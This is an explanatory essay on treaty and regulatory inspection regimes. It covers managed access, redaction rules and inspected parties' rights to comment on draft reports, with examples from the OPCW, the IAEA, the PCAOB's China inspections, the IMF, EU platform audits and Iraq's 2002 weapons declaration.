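Under Part X, a state that gives less than full access must make "every reasonable effort" to provide another way of settling the concern and to show that any object or building it has protected has no forbidden use. It must allow the greatest degree of access, though it may take account of constitutional limits on searches and protect its national security. It may not use either ground to hide a violation.

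At Eastmere, the managers might refuse to show the catalyst but offer purchase records, a look at the unit's outlet pipe and a restricted test of what flows through it. Inspectors who want to know whether the unit makes a nerve agent could find out from these. A general description of the company's good safety record would not be enough, because whatever the managers offer in place of the catalyst has to address the concern that prompted the inspection.

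A state could, however, make every reasonable effort and still leave the inspectors unable to answer their question. The test-ban protocol explicitly allows for this risk. It also requires every reasonable effort to satisfy the inspectors by alternative means, but it gives the inspected state the final decision on any access, subject to its treaty obligations. If the team shows credibly that it must enter a restricted site to fulfil its mandate, the state should admit some of the team's members, but the state judges whether the team has shown this.

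Article 7 of the Additional Protocol is stricter. A state may ask for managed access to protect information that could help others build nuclear weapons, to meet requirements for safety or physical protection, or to protect commercial secrets. The arrangements must still allow the agency to do what is necessary to give "credible assurance" that the place contains no undeclared nuclear material or activities. Under this wording, a state has not done enough if the agency is left without that assurance, even if the state tried hard.

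### How the Additional Protocol's negotiators settled the wording

The IAEA's Secretariat left managed access out of its first draft of the protocol because existing agreements already allowed something similar, such as special arrangements around a commercially sensitive step in a process. It added an article on managed access to the second draft after seeing how much more information the protocol would require. Rosenthal and colleagues used the records of the committee that negotiated the text in 1996 and 1997 to trace the later debate.

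Much of the argument was about which secrets states could protect from inspectors. The Secretariat had proposed safety and commercial grounds. Belgium wanted to add physical protection, meaning guards, fences and other defences against theft or attack. Germany wanted to protect knowledge useful to bomb-makers, especially the design of centrifuges that enrich uranium. The committee accepted both additions. Australia at first suggested national security as a ground but later worried that states would interpret it differently. Germany also proposed protecting "classified" information, but the Netherlands objected that a state could classify whatever it liked. The committee left out both "national security" and "classified". A state still decides which of its information is commercially sensitive, so the list limits which excuses a state can use but not how often it can use them.

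The negotiators also disagreed about what the agency should be able to establish. An early draft referred to activities necessary "to determine the absence" of undeclared material. Germany argued that nobody can determine this in practice. The Secretariat replied that it could do so at a specific location, though it did not claim to do so for a whole country. The final text refers to assurance instead of determination, and the United States supplied the word "credible". The committee did not accept Brazil's proposal to limit the agency to resolving inconsistencies in what a state had declared, which would have prevented it from checking a place merely to confirm that nothing was there.

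The text doesn't say who decides which activities are necessary. Greece proposed adding that the agency does, but the chairman thought the addition superfluous because everyone already understood it that way, and the words stayed out. Rosenthal and colleagues regard the record as explicit that the agency decides. But a government that wanted to keep inspectors out could point to the omission, and the agency would have to cite minutes from 1997 in reply.

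The words "every reasonable effort" are in Article 5, which covers access. Several states feared that their constitutions would not let them force a private company to admit inspectors. The Secretariat's early drafts therefore made access to places without nuclear material subject to constitutional limits on searches. Australia and others objected that a state can't sign a treaty and then use its own law as an excuse for not complying. Spain answered that a government could hardly promise access to private property it did not control.

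The Secretariat disliked that only parts of the text referred to constitutions, and pointed to the Chemical Weapons Convention's rule on alternative means. The chairman's next draft dropped the constitutional references and required a state that could not provide access to take "all possible measures". Germany proposed "every reasonable effort" to satisfy the agency through other means. Australia preferred the chairman's wording, but the United States and others accepted Germany's, saying that the phrase carried considerable weight in legal language. The chairman recorded that the committee regarded it as a serious obligation. Mexico had complained that the same phrase in another article was imprecise and might create loopholes.

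The compromise applies only when a state is unable to provide access to a place that has no nuclear material. If the place has nuclear material, the state must let the inspectors in, though it may still ask for managed access under Article 7.

### American inspectors and Chinese audit papers

The longest public dispute over these limits concerned inspections of audit firms. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002 after the Enron scandal, inspects the firms that audit companies listed on American stock exchanges, including firms abroad. To check whether an auditor had enough evidence for its opinion, inspectors read its working papers, the record of what it tested and found. These papers may contain a client's contracts, bank records and customers' names.

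For more than a decade, the PCAOB could not properly inspect audit work in mainland China, or in Hong Kong where the client had mainland operations. Chinese rules from 2009 kept the working papers in the country, and a securities law in force from March 2020 barred foreign regulators from gathering evidence there directly. Chinese officials wanted to vet the papers first, so the PCAOB received some with passages blacked out and others not at all. Both sides described the blacked-out passages as redacted, but they count as withheld here because the inspectors had never seen the text.

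China's concern was reasonable, because the papers of an oil company or a telecoms operator can contain state secrets as well as commercial ones, and few governments would let a foreign agency search them freely. But inspectors look for what an auditor failed to check, and in censored papers they can't tell whether something is missing because the auditor skipped it or because a censor removed it. The PCAOB also needed to choose which audits to examine, because a government making the choice could offer only the good ones.

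In April 2020 Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain listed in New York, disclosed that employees had fabricated sales worth about 2.2 billion yuan ($310 million). Luckin's auditor had helped to uncover the fraud, but the scandal still added to the pressure for the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, which became law that December. The act bans trading in a company's shares if, for three consecutive years, the company uses an auditor that the PCAOB can't inspect completely because of a foreign authority's position. In December 2021 the PCAOB formally found that it could not completely inspect firms based in mainland China or Hong Kong, which put more than 200 companies at risk of a trading ban. Congress cut the three-year period to two years in December 2022.

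The two sides signed an agreement on 26 August 2022. According to the American account, the PCAOB alone would choose the firms and audits, and its inspectors would see complete, unredacted working papers and could interview anyone at the firms whose audits they examined. The agreement set a view-only procedure for certain items, such as personal data, which inspectors could read but not keep. They could retain other information as needed. The Chinese regulator emphasised that the papers would pass through Chinese authorities, whose officials would also take part in the interviews. The two accounts are compatible, but they show that much depended on how the inspections were conducted in practice.

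The PCAOB tested the agreement at once. More than 30 of its staff spent nine weeks in Hong Kong examining eight audits, four by KPMG Huazhen and four by PwC Hong Kong. It concluded that it had received complete access and withdrew its finding on 15 December 2022. In May 2023 it reported serious deficiencies in all four KPMG audits and three of the four PwC audits, meaning that the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The PCAOB said that such rates were not unusual in a first inspection. It also tends to select risky audits, so the rate can't be generalized to all Chinese audits, but access to the previously closed papers did reveal serious deficiencies.

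The threat of delisting probably mattered more than the wording of the agreement, since view-only reading was not a new idea and years of talks without a deadline had failed. However, two weeks before the agreement, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, announced they would leave the New York exchange. A company with very sensitive papers could avoid inspection by giving up its listing, but a state can't so easily give up territory for the same purpose.

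The PCAOB had not publicly reinstated its finding by the end of 2025. The law has no expiry date, so the original threat behind the agreement remains in 2026. If China obstructs access again, the PCAOB can issue a new finding, and two consecutive years of such findings would lead to a trading ban.

### The hidden room

Managed access works well when a violation leaves traces in more than one place. Suppose another state accuses Eastmere of making a small amount of nerve agent in a locked basement laboratory. The company says it develops catalysts there and refuses to open it. Inspectors can sample the air and waste water outside the site, compare deliveries with known production and ask for a restricted test of the laboratory's drain. One of these checks would probably reveal nerve agent production by the tonne.

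But the laboratory may have made only a few grams and sealed its waste in jars. Part X allows up to 108 hours between the team's arrival in the country and its access to the site. During that time, inspectors may watch the exits and check vehicles that leave, but they may not check people or their private cars, so someone could carry out a jar in a coat pocket. Any remaining evidence may then be only in the locked room.

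In that case, a clean result everywhere else doesn't help the inspectors tell whether Eastmere is innocent or guilty, because they would find the rest of the plant clean either way. Inspecting more of the other rooms would make the report longer without improving its conclusion.

A refusal is evidence of guilt, but its strength depends on how often innocent parties also refuse. Suppose inspectors think there is a 5% chance that a party is guilty, and that guilty parties refuse to open such a room 90% of the time and innocent ones 30% of the time. A refusal then raises the chance of guilt to only about 14%. If innocent parties refused only 5% of the time, it would rise to almost 50%. Good tools therefore make a refusal more informative, because a company that can cover the catalyst, admit a single inspector and limit the test to listed chemicals has fewer innocent reasons to refuse.

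Even so, the inspectors can't honestly report that Eastmere complied or that it broke the treaty. They can say what they examined, what they found, and which question remains open and why. The IAEA already draws narrower conclusions when its evidence is incomplete. According to Rosenthal and colleagues, 82 states had both a full safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol in 2007, and the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material in 47 of them remained in peaceful use. For the other 35, which it was still evaluating, it drew that conclusion only about declared material.

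Iraq shows what can go wrong when readers miss that difference. Before 1991, the IAEA inspected declared Iraqi facilities while Iraq pursued parts of its secret weapons programme in neighbouring buildings at some of the same sites. Rosenthal and colleagues explain in their history of the protocol's origins that the safeguards agreement essentially limited inspectors to certain points in the declared facilities. A finding that nothing was wrong at those points could be accurate and still falsely reassure readers about the site as a whole.

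For this reason, the limitation belongs in the report. Part X requires a challenge inspection report to assess the access and cooperation the inspectors received, and how far these enabled them to fulfil their mandate. Under the Indian manual, unresolved ambiguities go into the inspection report and the two sides take them up later. Financial auditors do something similar. If they can't get enough evidence on one important item, they give a qualified opinion that excludes that item, and if the gap could affect the accounts as a whole, they decline to give an opinion.

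Reporting limits on access also reduces what the inspected party can gain by imposing them. If a report said only that inspectors found no violation, a guilty company could close the one room with the evidence and receive the same report as an innocent company that had opened everything. A record of refusals over several inspections can reveal a pattern that no single team would notice.

The objection is that an innocent company with a real secret then falls under public or diplomatic suspicion, and that a competitor may learn from the description of the limit where to look. Careful wording can reduce the second problem. Inspectors can write that they could not examine one laboratory and so could not exclude small-scale production there, without revealing that Eastmere keeps its catalyst research in the basement. The suspicion is harder to remove, because it comes from a true statement about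 what the inspectors don't know. The company can reduce it only by offering better evidence.

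## Removing information from a report

Inspectors who have seen everything they need may still have to keep some of it out of their report. Redaction does less damage than withholding, but it lets someone choose what readers learn, and redaction rules differ mainly in who that is. The inspected party may be able to veto the inclusion of information, or only to ask the inspectorate to remove it. A law or policy may also fix the permitted grounds for redaction in advance.

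### A veto for the inspected party

The US Government Accountability Office cannot declassify information, so its reports on secret programmes are subject to something close to a veto. The Defense Department, for example, decides which parts of a draft about its own weapons are classified or too sensitive to publish. The office then publishes a version without this material, with a notice of the omission at the start, and members of Congress can receive the full version.

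The argument for a veto is that the owner of a secret understands it best. An auditor may not realise that a harmless-looking maintenance date, combined with a published budget, reveals when a radar will be out of service. But a veto also lets the owner cut passages that are only embarrassing.

A US Senate committee faced this problem when it investigated the CIA's secret detention and interrogation of terrorism suspects. In 2014 it asked for permission to publish a summary of about 500 pages, and the White House let the CIA lead the review. The version returned in August had about 15% of the text blacked out. Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the committee, objected that the cuts removed facts on which its findings rested. After four months of negotiation, the committee published the summary with about 7% blacked out. The government agreed to release roughly half of what it had first called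 too secret to publish, but only because the committee had political power. An accounting firm or a small inspectorate would probably have had to accept the August version.

### Requests that the inspectorate decides

A state that undergoes a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention can ask for information to be removed from the report, but the Technical Secretariat decides. Part X of the Verification Annex, as reproduced on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, gives the state a draft of the final report within 20 days of the end of the inspection. The state may identify confidential information unrelated to chemical weapons that it thinks should not leave the Secretariat. The Secretariat considers the request and adopts it "using its own discretion, wherever possible".

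If inspectors came to Eastmere on such a mission, Britain could ask them to cut the catalyst recipe from their report. It could not use this right to remove the fact that the company took nine hours to produce its ledger, because the delay is no secret. It also could not remove a finding of a trace of nerve agent in a drain, even if the drain were confidential, because such traces are what the inspectors came to find.

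The test-ban treaty has a similar rule with a much shorter deadline. Under Article IV of the CTBTO's published text, the inspected state has 48 hours to comment on the draft and identify information that is unrelated to the inspection's purpose and should stay inside the Secretariat. That is a short time for a report on a search of a wide area. But the state doesn't have to show that the information is confidential, and the Director-General must incorporate its proposals "wherever possible", with no mention of his discretion.

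This wording is better read as requiring the Director-General to make only those cuts that leave the report's compulsory contents in place, although a state could argue that it covers every cut he is physically able to make. The same article says that a report must cover what the team did, the relevant facts it found, how well the state cooperated and how much access it gave. If the Director-General removed any of these, the report would no longer be the one the treaty requires. A list of compulsory contents therefore protects a report better than a general instruction to resist unreasonable requests, because the inspectorate can cite the list in an argument.

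Part X lets the inspected state request cuts too late to protect secrets in the preliminary report. The inspectors submit that report within 72 hours of returning to their office, and the Director-General promptly sends it to the Executive Council and to the state that made the accusation. The inspected state can request cuts only to the later draft, and by then its accuser may have had the preliminary report for two weeks. The inspectors have to take the Convention's confidentiality rules into account when they write the preliminary report, but if they include a secret by mistake, nobody can undo the disclosure. Under the test-ban treaty, the inspected state sees the draft of a report before anyone circulates it.

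Neither rule has yet been used, so there is no record to judge it by.

### A fixed list of grounds at the IMF

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) has long redacted reports and publishes figures on its redactions. It lends to governments and reviews each member state's economy, usually every year. Its staff visit the country, receive confidential data and write a report for the Executive Board, which represents the members. The report contains advice and does not rule on whether the state has broken a treaty, but a frank paragraph about weak banks can do as much harm as an inspector's finding.

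According to the IMF's *2024 Review of the Fund's Transparency Policy and Open Archives Policy* (2024), a government can have material deleted from the published version of a report on two main grounds. The first is that the material is highly market-sensitive. Such material is mostly about exchange rates, interest rates, the financial sector and the government's ability to pay its debts. Under the decision that staff proposed to the Board that year, it must not already be public, must be relevant to markets in the near term, and must be specific enough to create a clear risk of "triggering a disruptive market reaction". The second ground is that the material gives unpublished details of a policy the government plans to carry out, and disclosing them early would seriously undermine its ability to do so.

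The IMF explicitly rules out political embarrassment as a ground for removing information. If staff write that a finance ministry hid debts before an election, the passage stays unless it meets one of the tests. The IMF argues that nobody can apply a test of political sensitivity consistently, so each report would become a negotiation. Some material also has special protection against deletion. A government that has borrowed from the IMF generally can't remove information about the conditions attached to its loan.

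The government requests deletions in writing, normally no later than a week after the Board has discussed the report. The Managing Director, who heads the staff, decides whether to grant them and may allow minor rephrasing so that the remaining text doesn't mislead. The Board then receives a copy with every change marked and justified. Since the Board received the uncut report before its discussion, a deletion changes only the published version. If the deletions would leave a text that undermined the IMF's overall assessment and credibility, the Managing Director must recommend that the Board not publish the report.

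A neighbouring country can also ask to have a passage about itself deleted. In the regular reviews, the country under review can't block such a request, though it can take a serious disagreement to the Board. Few other redaction rules give a third party any say over its own confidential information.

Governments use these rights sparingly. The IMF counted deletions in about 12% of the country papers it published between 2014 and 2022, excluding two pandemic years with very few requests. The share was about 21% between 2009 and 2012, when the financial crisis made remarks about banks sensitive. The IMF approved about 64% of the requests, and market sensitivity accounted for roughly three quarters of the approved deletions. Staff later re-examined a sample and concluded that they should have refused about 5% of the deletions.

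These figures cover only requests that the staff teams passed on. About 30% of team leaders said they screened out requests that they thought fell outside the rules, so the true refusal rate is higher than 36%. The figures also omit a set of targeted deletions that the IMF introduced in 2022 for countries that borrow on financial markets. These deletions remove the near-term risk assessment and the mechanical signal on whether the country's debt is sustainable, which might be the parts of the report that interest investors most.

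The IMF's earlier record was worse. *IMF Modifies Disclosure Policy to Address Deletions, Delay* (2005) describes an internal IMF review that found corrections and deletions had substantively changed more than a third of published reports. That share includes corrections, so it isn't comparable with the later 12%. The deletions often removed parts of the IMF's own assessments and recommendations.

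A list of grounds for deletion can omit a legitimate one. In three recent cases, IMF staff had included confidential information by mistake. It met neither test for deletion, so the IMF had to remove it under a special procedure. In November 2024 the Board agreed to write that procedure into the policy. Staff had proposed that the government must substantiate its claim to have supplied the information in confidence, and that the staff who received it must confirm this. Without some such check, a government could claim that information was confidential merely because it regretted disclosing it.

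The IMF can't publish a country report without the country's consent, so a government that loses an argument over one paragraph could retaliate by blocking the whole report. This appears to be uncommon. Of 1,628 country papers between 2014 and 2022, 65 stayed unpublished, and only three of those involved a refused deletion. Out of 11,502 requests for deletions and corrections, governments took about 25 disputes to the IMF's management, which overruled the staff in five. Where management upheld a refusal, nine reports were published and four were not. But staff know that a government can block publication when they decide on a request, and the figures don't reveal how often they gave way to keep a government willing to publish.

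### Audits of online platforms

The European Union's Digital Services Act also lists the grounds for redaction, but lets the audited company apply them. The act requires the largest online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor checks whether the company meets its duties under the act, such as assessing and reducing the risks its service creates. The company must then publish the auditor's report.

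Before publishing the report, the company may remove information if publication might disclose its own or its users' confidential information, create significant weaknesses in the security of its service, undermine public security or harm users. The European Commission and the national regulator receive the complete report and the company's reasons for the cuts. Some recent American AI statutes also let developers redact what they publish.

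An audit of a video platform might describe the signals the company uses to detect accounts run by children. Publishing those signals could help adults who pose as children avoid detection, so there is a good case for removing them. The same report might record that the system misses a third of accounts run by children. The company could call that figure confidential too, since "confidential information" is a much looser test than the IMF's definition of market sensitivity. The regulator would see the figure and could challenge its removal, but parents would not know that it had been removed.

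The first batch of audit reports appeared in late 2024 and another followed a year later. In the first batch, auditors concluded that many platforms had failed to meet at least some of their duties, and those verdicts remained in the public versions. The companies therefore did not use redaction to hide every bad result. It is harder to tell whether they hid unfavourable details beneath the verdicts, because they give their reasons for each cut to the regulators and not to the public. Some auditors also gave no conclusion on duties that the Commission was then investigating, so a missing conclusion in a public report is not necessarily a redaction.

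The arrangement depends on how carefully regulators check what platforms remove. IMF staff decide on each request for deletion before publication, while a platform removes text first and hears any objection afterwards. The platform's process saves the regulator work and gets reports out sooner. But a platform that removes too much loses little if the regulator only tells it, months later, to restore a paragraph.

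### Iraq's declaration of December 2002

In November 2002 the United Nations Security Council ordered Iraq to give a complete account of its programmes for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and missiles. Iraq delivered about 12,000 pages on 7 December. Iraq wrote this declaration itself, but the inspectorates had to decide what the Council's 15 members could safely read, because parts of it explained how to make weapons.

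The Council had agreed that the inspectors would remove the dangerous material before any member received a copy. The United States then persuaded the Council's president, the Colombian ambassador, to release the full text at once to the five permanent members. American officials took the Council's copy to Washington and duplicated it for Britain, China, France and Russia. The five advised the inspectors on what to remove. UNMOVIC, the UN's new inspectorate for Iraq, and the IAEA prepared an edited version about a quarter as long, which the ten elected members received on 17 December.

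Syria, then an elected member, protested that the Council had broken its own agreement. Norway also objected to unequal treatment. Iraq accused the United States of wanting a chance to tamper with the text. Kofi Annan, the UN Secretary-General, called the handling of the matter unfortunate.

The permanent five had a reasonable argument on nuclear matters. They already had nuclear weapons and would learn little from Iraq's designs, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids them to help other states acquire such weapons. Syria's case was weaker than it looked, because it had a secret chemical weapons programme, which it admitted in 2013. Equal access to the text for every Council member would have given Syria whatever the Iraqis had learned about nerve agents.

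But the edited version also left out the names of foreign companies that had supplied Iraq. The Council had agreed to cuts because of the danger of spreading weapons knowledge, and a list of suppliers doesn't teach anyone to make a weapon. Hans Blix, who led UNMOVIC, had a different and perhaps good reason to withhold the names: inspectors needed the companies to keep giving them information. Within days a Berlin newspaper, *die tageszeitung*, published names from the full text, including German and American firms. The omission then looked like an attempt by powerful states to spare their own industries. UNMOVIC could have reduced that suspicion by stating how much it had removed for each reason.

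### When the finding contains the secret

Most redactions are easy because the finding doesn't depend on the secret. The inspectors can delete the recipe for Eastmere's catalyst and still report that the plant made nothing forbidden. Redaction is harder when the secret is the evidence, as with Eastmere's high yield. If the inspectors accept the plant's records, it is because they have learned that the catalyst raises output by a fifth, from 50 tonnes to 60. A reader who doubts the records needs that number, but publishing it would also reveal it to competitors.

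The simplest solution is to paraphrase. Inspectors can write that they examined the process and that it explains the recorded output. The Chemical Weapons Convention's confidentiality annex requires something similar, in that the Secretariat must, if necessary, process information into less sensitive forms before releasing a report. Paraphrase works well for a favourable finding that nobody disputes, but badly for an accusation. If the report states only that there is evidence of undeclared production in one unit, and the inspected state denies it, other governments have to choose between two assertions.

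Replacing a figure with a range gives the reader more information than deleting it. When the European Commission publishes a merger decision, it marks each omission with brackets and, where possible, substitutes a range or a general description, so that a market share of 24% becomes 20–30%. But readers can combine a range with other figures in the report to infer what was withheld. Suppose the inspectors give Eastmere's output as 55 to 65 tonnes but state the exact amount of raw material. A competitor who knows that this amount normally yields 50 tonnes can work out that the catalyst adds between 10% and 30%. If the inspectors give the raw material as a range too, equivalent to a normal yield of 45 to 55 tonnes, the catalyst could add anywhere from 0% to 44%, and the competitor learns little. But with ranges that wide, several tonnes could go missing without any reader noticing.

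A better method is to publish the result of the mass balance and leave out the figures that go into it. At Eastmere, the report can state that the inspectors accounted for all the declared chemical to within half a tonne. Readers can then judge whether any was diverted, and competitors can't work out the yield. The method only works for questions with a numerical answer and a threshold that matters, so it would not help with a judgement such as whether a company's managers take safety seriously.

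An inspectorate can also move the evidence into a confidential annex, as Part X requires for challenge inspections. The report summarises the findings "in a general way", and the detailed information about the suspected violation goes into an appendix that the Secretariat keeps under safeguards. This protects secrets well, but the Executive Council has to judge whether a state has broken the Convention while the most relevant details stay with the Secretariat. The IMF lets its Board read everything and withholds information only from the public, which is a better arrangement where the deciding body can keep a secret. The OPCW's Council includes rivals of the inspected state, so the Convention's negotiators had more reason to be careful.

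The appendix matters most for dangerous knowledge. If the inspectors discovered a short way of turning Eastmere's product into a nerve agent, Britain could not flag the passage, because its right to do so covers only information unrelated to chemical weapons. The method would be protected only if the inspectors chose to put it in the appendix and describe it vaguely in the report.

The last technique is to have a neutral referee read the secret and tell others whether the finding follows from it, or whether a proposed cut is justified. In EU competition cases, a company that disagrees with the Commission's investigators about what is confidential can take the question to a hearing officer, who works independently of them, and then to court. A referee suits disputes that depend on a few documents. The referee needs enough expertise to understand the secret, and is one more person who might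 leak it. The inspected party and the inspectorate also have to agree on a referee, which is harder between hostile governments than between a company and a regulator.

Between 1996 and 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on using a machine, instead of a neutral third party, to confirm that sealed containers held plutonium from dismantled weapons without revealing the weapons' design. A detector would measure the contents behind an "information barrier" and show the inspector only a green or a red light. They demonstrated prototypes but never put the system into use. The machine itself had to be inspected, because the owner needed to be sure that it could not leak the measurement and the inspector needed to be sure that the owner had not rigged it to show green.

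If none of these techniques works, the inspectorate can still state that it has a finding it can't publish, and give the finding in full to whoever must act on it. Acknowledging the gap is better than publishing an incomplete report that seems complete, because readers will rely on such a report. The IMF's rule against publishing a badly weakened report follows the same logic.

### Whether to mark each cut

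When a cut is marked, readers can see that something is missing and roughly how much, and outsiders can challenge it. Marking also discourages the inspected party from asking for too many cuts, since a page of black bars looks bad. Without marks, outsiders cannot distinguish a mild report from a severe one softened by cuts.

Marking a deletion can reveal what was removed. In 2004 two computer scientists, David Naccache and Claire Whelan, studied a declassified American intelligence memo with a single word blacked out. They measured the gap, tested which dictionary words would fit it in that typeface, and then used the sentence's grammar and meaning to settle on "Egyptian". A mark of fixed length would have prevented this. But it would not help with a report on a fragile banking system, where a visible deletion under the heading "liquidity" might start the panic that the deletion was meant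 to prevent. This is a good reason for the IMF to show each change to its Board while letting staff edit the published text so that deletions aren't visible.

The US Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request government records, offers a sensible compromise. An agency must show how much it has deleted and on which legal ground, unless showing this would harm the interest that the ground protects. The exception is narrow, so agencies still normally mark their cuts. If UNMOVIC had used such a rule in 2002, the Security Council's elected members could have told which cuts covered weapons design and which covered suppliers' names.

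Even when redactions are clearly marked, readers cannot tell whether the missing text would have changed the conclusion. Only someone who has read that text can tell them, in a redaction statement like those some evaluators of AI models have begun to publish. The inspectorate should issue the statement, because readers have little reason to believe an inspected party that says it removed nothing important.

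## The right to comment on a draft and to have a reply attached

Inspected parties use the draft stage to ask for redactions, but they often care more about correcting, or at least answering, findings that are wrong or one-sided. Inspectorates therefore let them comment on the draft, have a reply attached to the report, or both. The rules differ on how long the inspected party has to respond, whether the inspectorate must consider the response, and whether it must attach the response to the report.

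### The OPCW's thirty days

The deadlines in the Chemical Weapons Convention's Verification Annex run from the end of the inspection. Suppose the team finishes at Eastmere at noon on 1 May.

- By noon on 2 May, the team has met British officials and the plant's managers to clear up ambiguities. It has given them its preliminary findings in writing, with a list of samples and copies of any papers it wants to take away.
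- By 11 May, the team has written its final report, which it sends to the British government at once.
- The government may "immediately" make written comments, which the team annexes to the report.
- By 31 May, the report and the comments have reached the Director-General.

The Director-General asks Britain for clarification if the report contains an uncertainty or if the state cooperated badly. He informs the Executive Council if the doubt remains.

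The Annex doesn't define "immediately". If the inspectors use all ten of their days, the state has at most 20 days, and an official who took all 20 would hardly be acting immediately. In that time the government has to send the report to Eastmere, wait for the managers' answer and check it for secrets. India's National Authority CWC, which deals with the OPCW on India's behalf, describes the same sequence. Its officials and the plant's staff review the preliminary findings on site, and the final report follows within ten days for comments.

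Eastmere's best chance to change the text is therefore in the first 24 hours, when the people who know the tanks and the ledger can talk to the inspectors in person. Once the final report arrives, the Annex requires the inspectors to attach the state's comments, but they don't have to consider them. If someone in The Hague introduced a mistake while revising the figures, Britain could insist only that a comment pointing it out be attached to the report.

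The annex is also easy to overlook. In the OPCW's 2016 template for plants that make Schedule 1 chemicals, the state's comments go in Annex H, after the tables of declared and verified quantities, and any differing observations by the inspectors go in Annex I. The OPCW's 2015 template for plants that make unscheduled chemicals uses Annexes F and G for these. Both templates open with a summary that has headings for uncertainties and for the state's cooperation but none for its comments. An official who read only the summary of a report on Eastmere might learn that the company took nine hours to produce its ledger, but not that it blamed a fire drill for the delay.

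In the 2015 template, the preliminary findings have one heading for "pending issues", while the final report separates issues that need further attention from uncertainties, which are more serious. A problem can therefore be graded after the inspectors have left, and the state may first see the grade when it can only annex a comment.

The rules for challenge inspections are almost the opposite. Part X, as the Federation of American Scientists reproduces it, requires the Secretariat to consider the state's proposed changes to the draft but doesn't mention an annexed reply. The Annex's general rules apply to every inspection unless the special rules differ, so Britain could argue that it keeps its right to annex comments. An opponent could answer that Part X sets out its own reporting procedure, and no state has yet had a reason to test the question.

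### Deadlines and duties elsewhere

The test-ban treaty imposes both duties. Under the text published by the CTBTO, the Director-General must consider the inspected state's proposed changes and annex its comments and explanations to the report. But the state has only 48 hours to respond. An inspection can last 60 days, and the Executive Council may extend it by up to 70 more, so a state could have two days to answer four months of work. Speed makes sense during the search, because aftershocks and radioactive gases fade, but it is harder to justify after the team has left. The state does get another chance to respond, because the Council also receives the state's own assessment and lets the state take part, without a vote, when it discusses the report.

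Air accident investigators allow more time. ICAO's Annex 13 requires the investigating state to send its draft to the other states involved, such as those where the aircraft was registered, designed and built. Those states used to have 60 days to comment. The July 2024 edition gives them 30 days, or 60 if they ask for an extension, according to *ICAO Annex 13 at a Glance* (2026), a summary by the airlines' trade association, IATA, and the pilots' federation, IFALPA. The European Commission had listed the shorter period among the changes planned for that edition.

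Under the older wording of Annex 13, which ICAO reproduces in its training slides, investigators must either amend the draft to include the substance of a comment or append the comment if the state that wrote it wishes. IATA and IFALPA describe the current rule similarly, saying that investigators should append comments they don't accept. Comments have to be "significant and substantiated". ICAO also expects the draft to reach the airline and the companies that designed and assembled the aircraft, though each gets it through its government, as Eastmere does.

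A duty to attach comments works only if the investigator obeys it. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines Boeing 737 MAX crashed, killing 157 people. American accident investigators commented on Ethiopia's draft report and asked for more about how the crew had handled the emergency. When Ethiopia issued the final report in December 2022, the Americans complained that it omitted their comments and instead linked to an outdated version of them. They published the comments themselves, as did their French counterparts. A company that had signed a confidentiality agreement probably could not publish its comments as these government agencies did.

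Auditors have the most developed rules. The Government Accountability Office writes the US government auditing standards, known as the Yellow Book, for audits of public money. In an audit of how well a programme performs, the auditors must obtain the views of the responsible officials and report them, either by reproducing a written response or by summarising it. If the officials comment only orally, the auditors write a summary and ask them to confirm it is accurate. The standards require auditors to give officials a reasonable period to comment but don't set a number of days. The office usually gives agencies 7 to 30 days.

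The European Court of Auditors, the EU's external auditor, sends its provisional observations in confidence to the institution it has examined, most often the European Commission. For a special report on a particular policy or programme, the institution generally has six weeks to answer. The two sides discuss the disputed passages, and the Court then publishes the institution's replies with the report. The published replies contain only the disagreements left after those private discussions, so readers can't tell how much the Court changed its observations.

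At the PCAOB, an audit firm normally has 30 days to respond in writing to a draft report. After considering the response, the Board may revise the report or send its inspectors back. By law it must attach the response to the final report, after removing whatever the firm has reasonably identified as confidential. If the Board corrects a mistake because of a comment, it routinely agrees to leave that comment out. Readers then don't have to read objections to text that has been corrected, but they also can't see how much the firm got changed. The Board also withholds comments on the parts of a report that the law initially keeps confidential, unless the firm asks it to publish those comments.

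| Procedure | Deadline for comments | Duty to consider them | Duty to attach them |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPCW, routine inspection | "Immediately", with the report due by day 30 | None stated for the final report | Yes |
| Test-ban treaty | 48 hours | Yes, and to adopt changes wherever possible | Yes |
| ICAO Annex 13 | 30 days, or 60 on request | Yes, if significant and substantiated | Yes, if not accepted |
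| US government auditing standards | A reasonable period | Yes, and to explain any disagreement | Yes, in full or as a summary |
| European Court of Auditors, special reports | Generally six weeks | Yes, in a joint review of disputed passages | Yes |
| PCAOB | Normally 30 days | The Board acts as it thinks appropriate | Yes, without confidential material |

All six inspectorates attach the inspected party's reply, but they differ on how seriously they must consider it. Attaching a reply takes an inspectorate little effort because its own text doesn't change. A duty to consider comments takes more staff time and creates a record that the inspected party can complain about. But it also gets mistakes corrected, so an inspected party that has to choose between the two should usually prefer the duty to consider comments.

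### The IAEA's Board and Iran's notes

In nuclear safeguards, the state's formal opportunity to reply comes after the inspectorate has reported. Under paragraph 19 of INFCIRC/153, reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, the Board of Governors of the International Atomic Energy Agency may find that the agency can't verify that a state has kept its nuclear material out of weapons. The Board may then report the state under the agency's Statute, and the case can reach the UN Security Council. But the Board must give the state "every reasonable opportunity" to provide any necessary reassurance.

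Unlike a right of comment, this opportunity lets the state address the governments that will judge it, not the officials who wrote the report. Paragraph 19 doesn't entitle the state to see a draft or have a reply attached, and it sets no deadline. A state can also ask the Board to consider a question about how the agreement applies, and the Board must invite it to that discussion. The state can't appeal a finding under paragraph 19, because paragraph 22 excludes such findings from arbitration.

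This arrangement makes some sense because a nuclear dispute is often about a building or a missing record, and a state reassures the Board more by opening the building to inspectors than by improving the report's wording. It works less well when the report is wrong, because the Board may have read the mistake before the state can answer it.

Iran has dealt with this by writing its own replies to the Director General's reports. For years its mission in Vienna has sent the agency "explanatory notes", often answering the reports paragraph by paragraph, and the agency has circulated them at Iran's request as information circulars (INFCIRCs). Iran has repeatedly argued in them that the documents behind the suspicion of weapons work were forgeries from hostile intelligence services, and that some of the agency's demands rest on unlawful resolutions.

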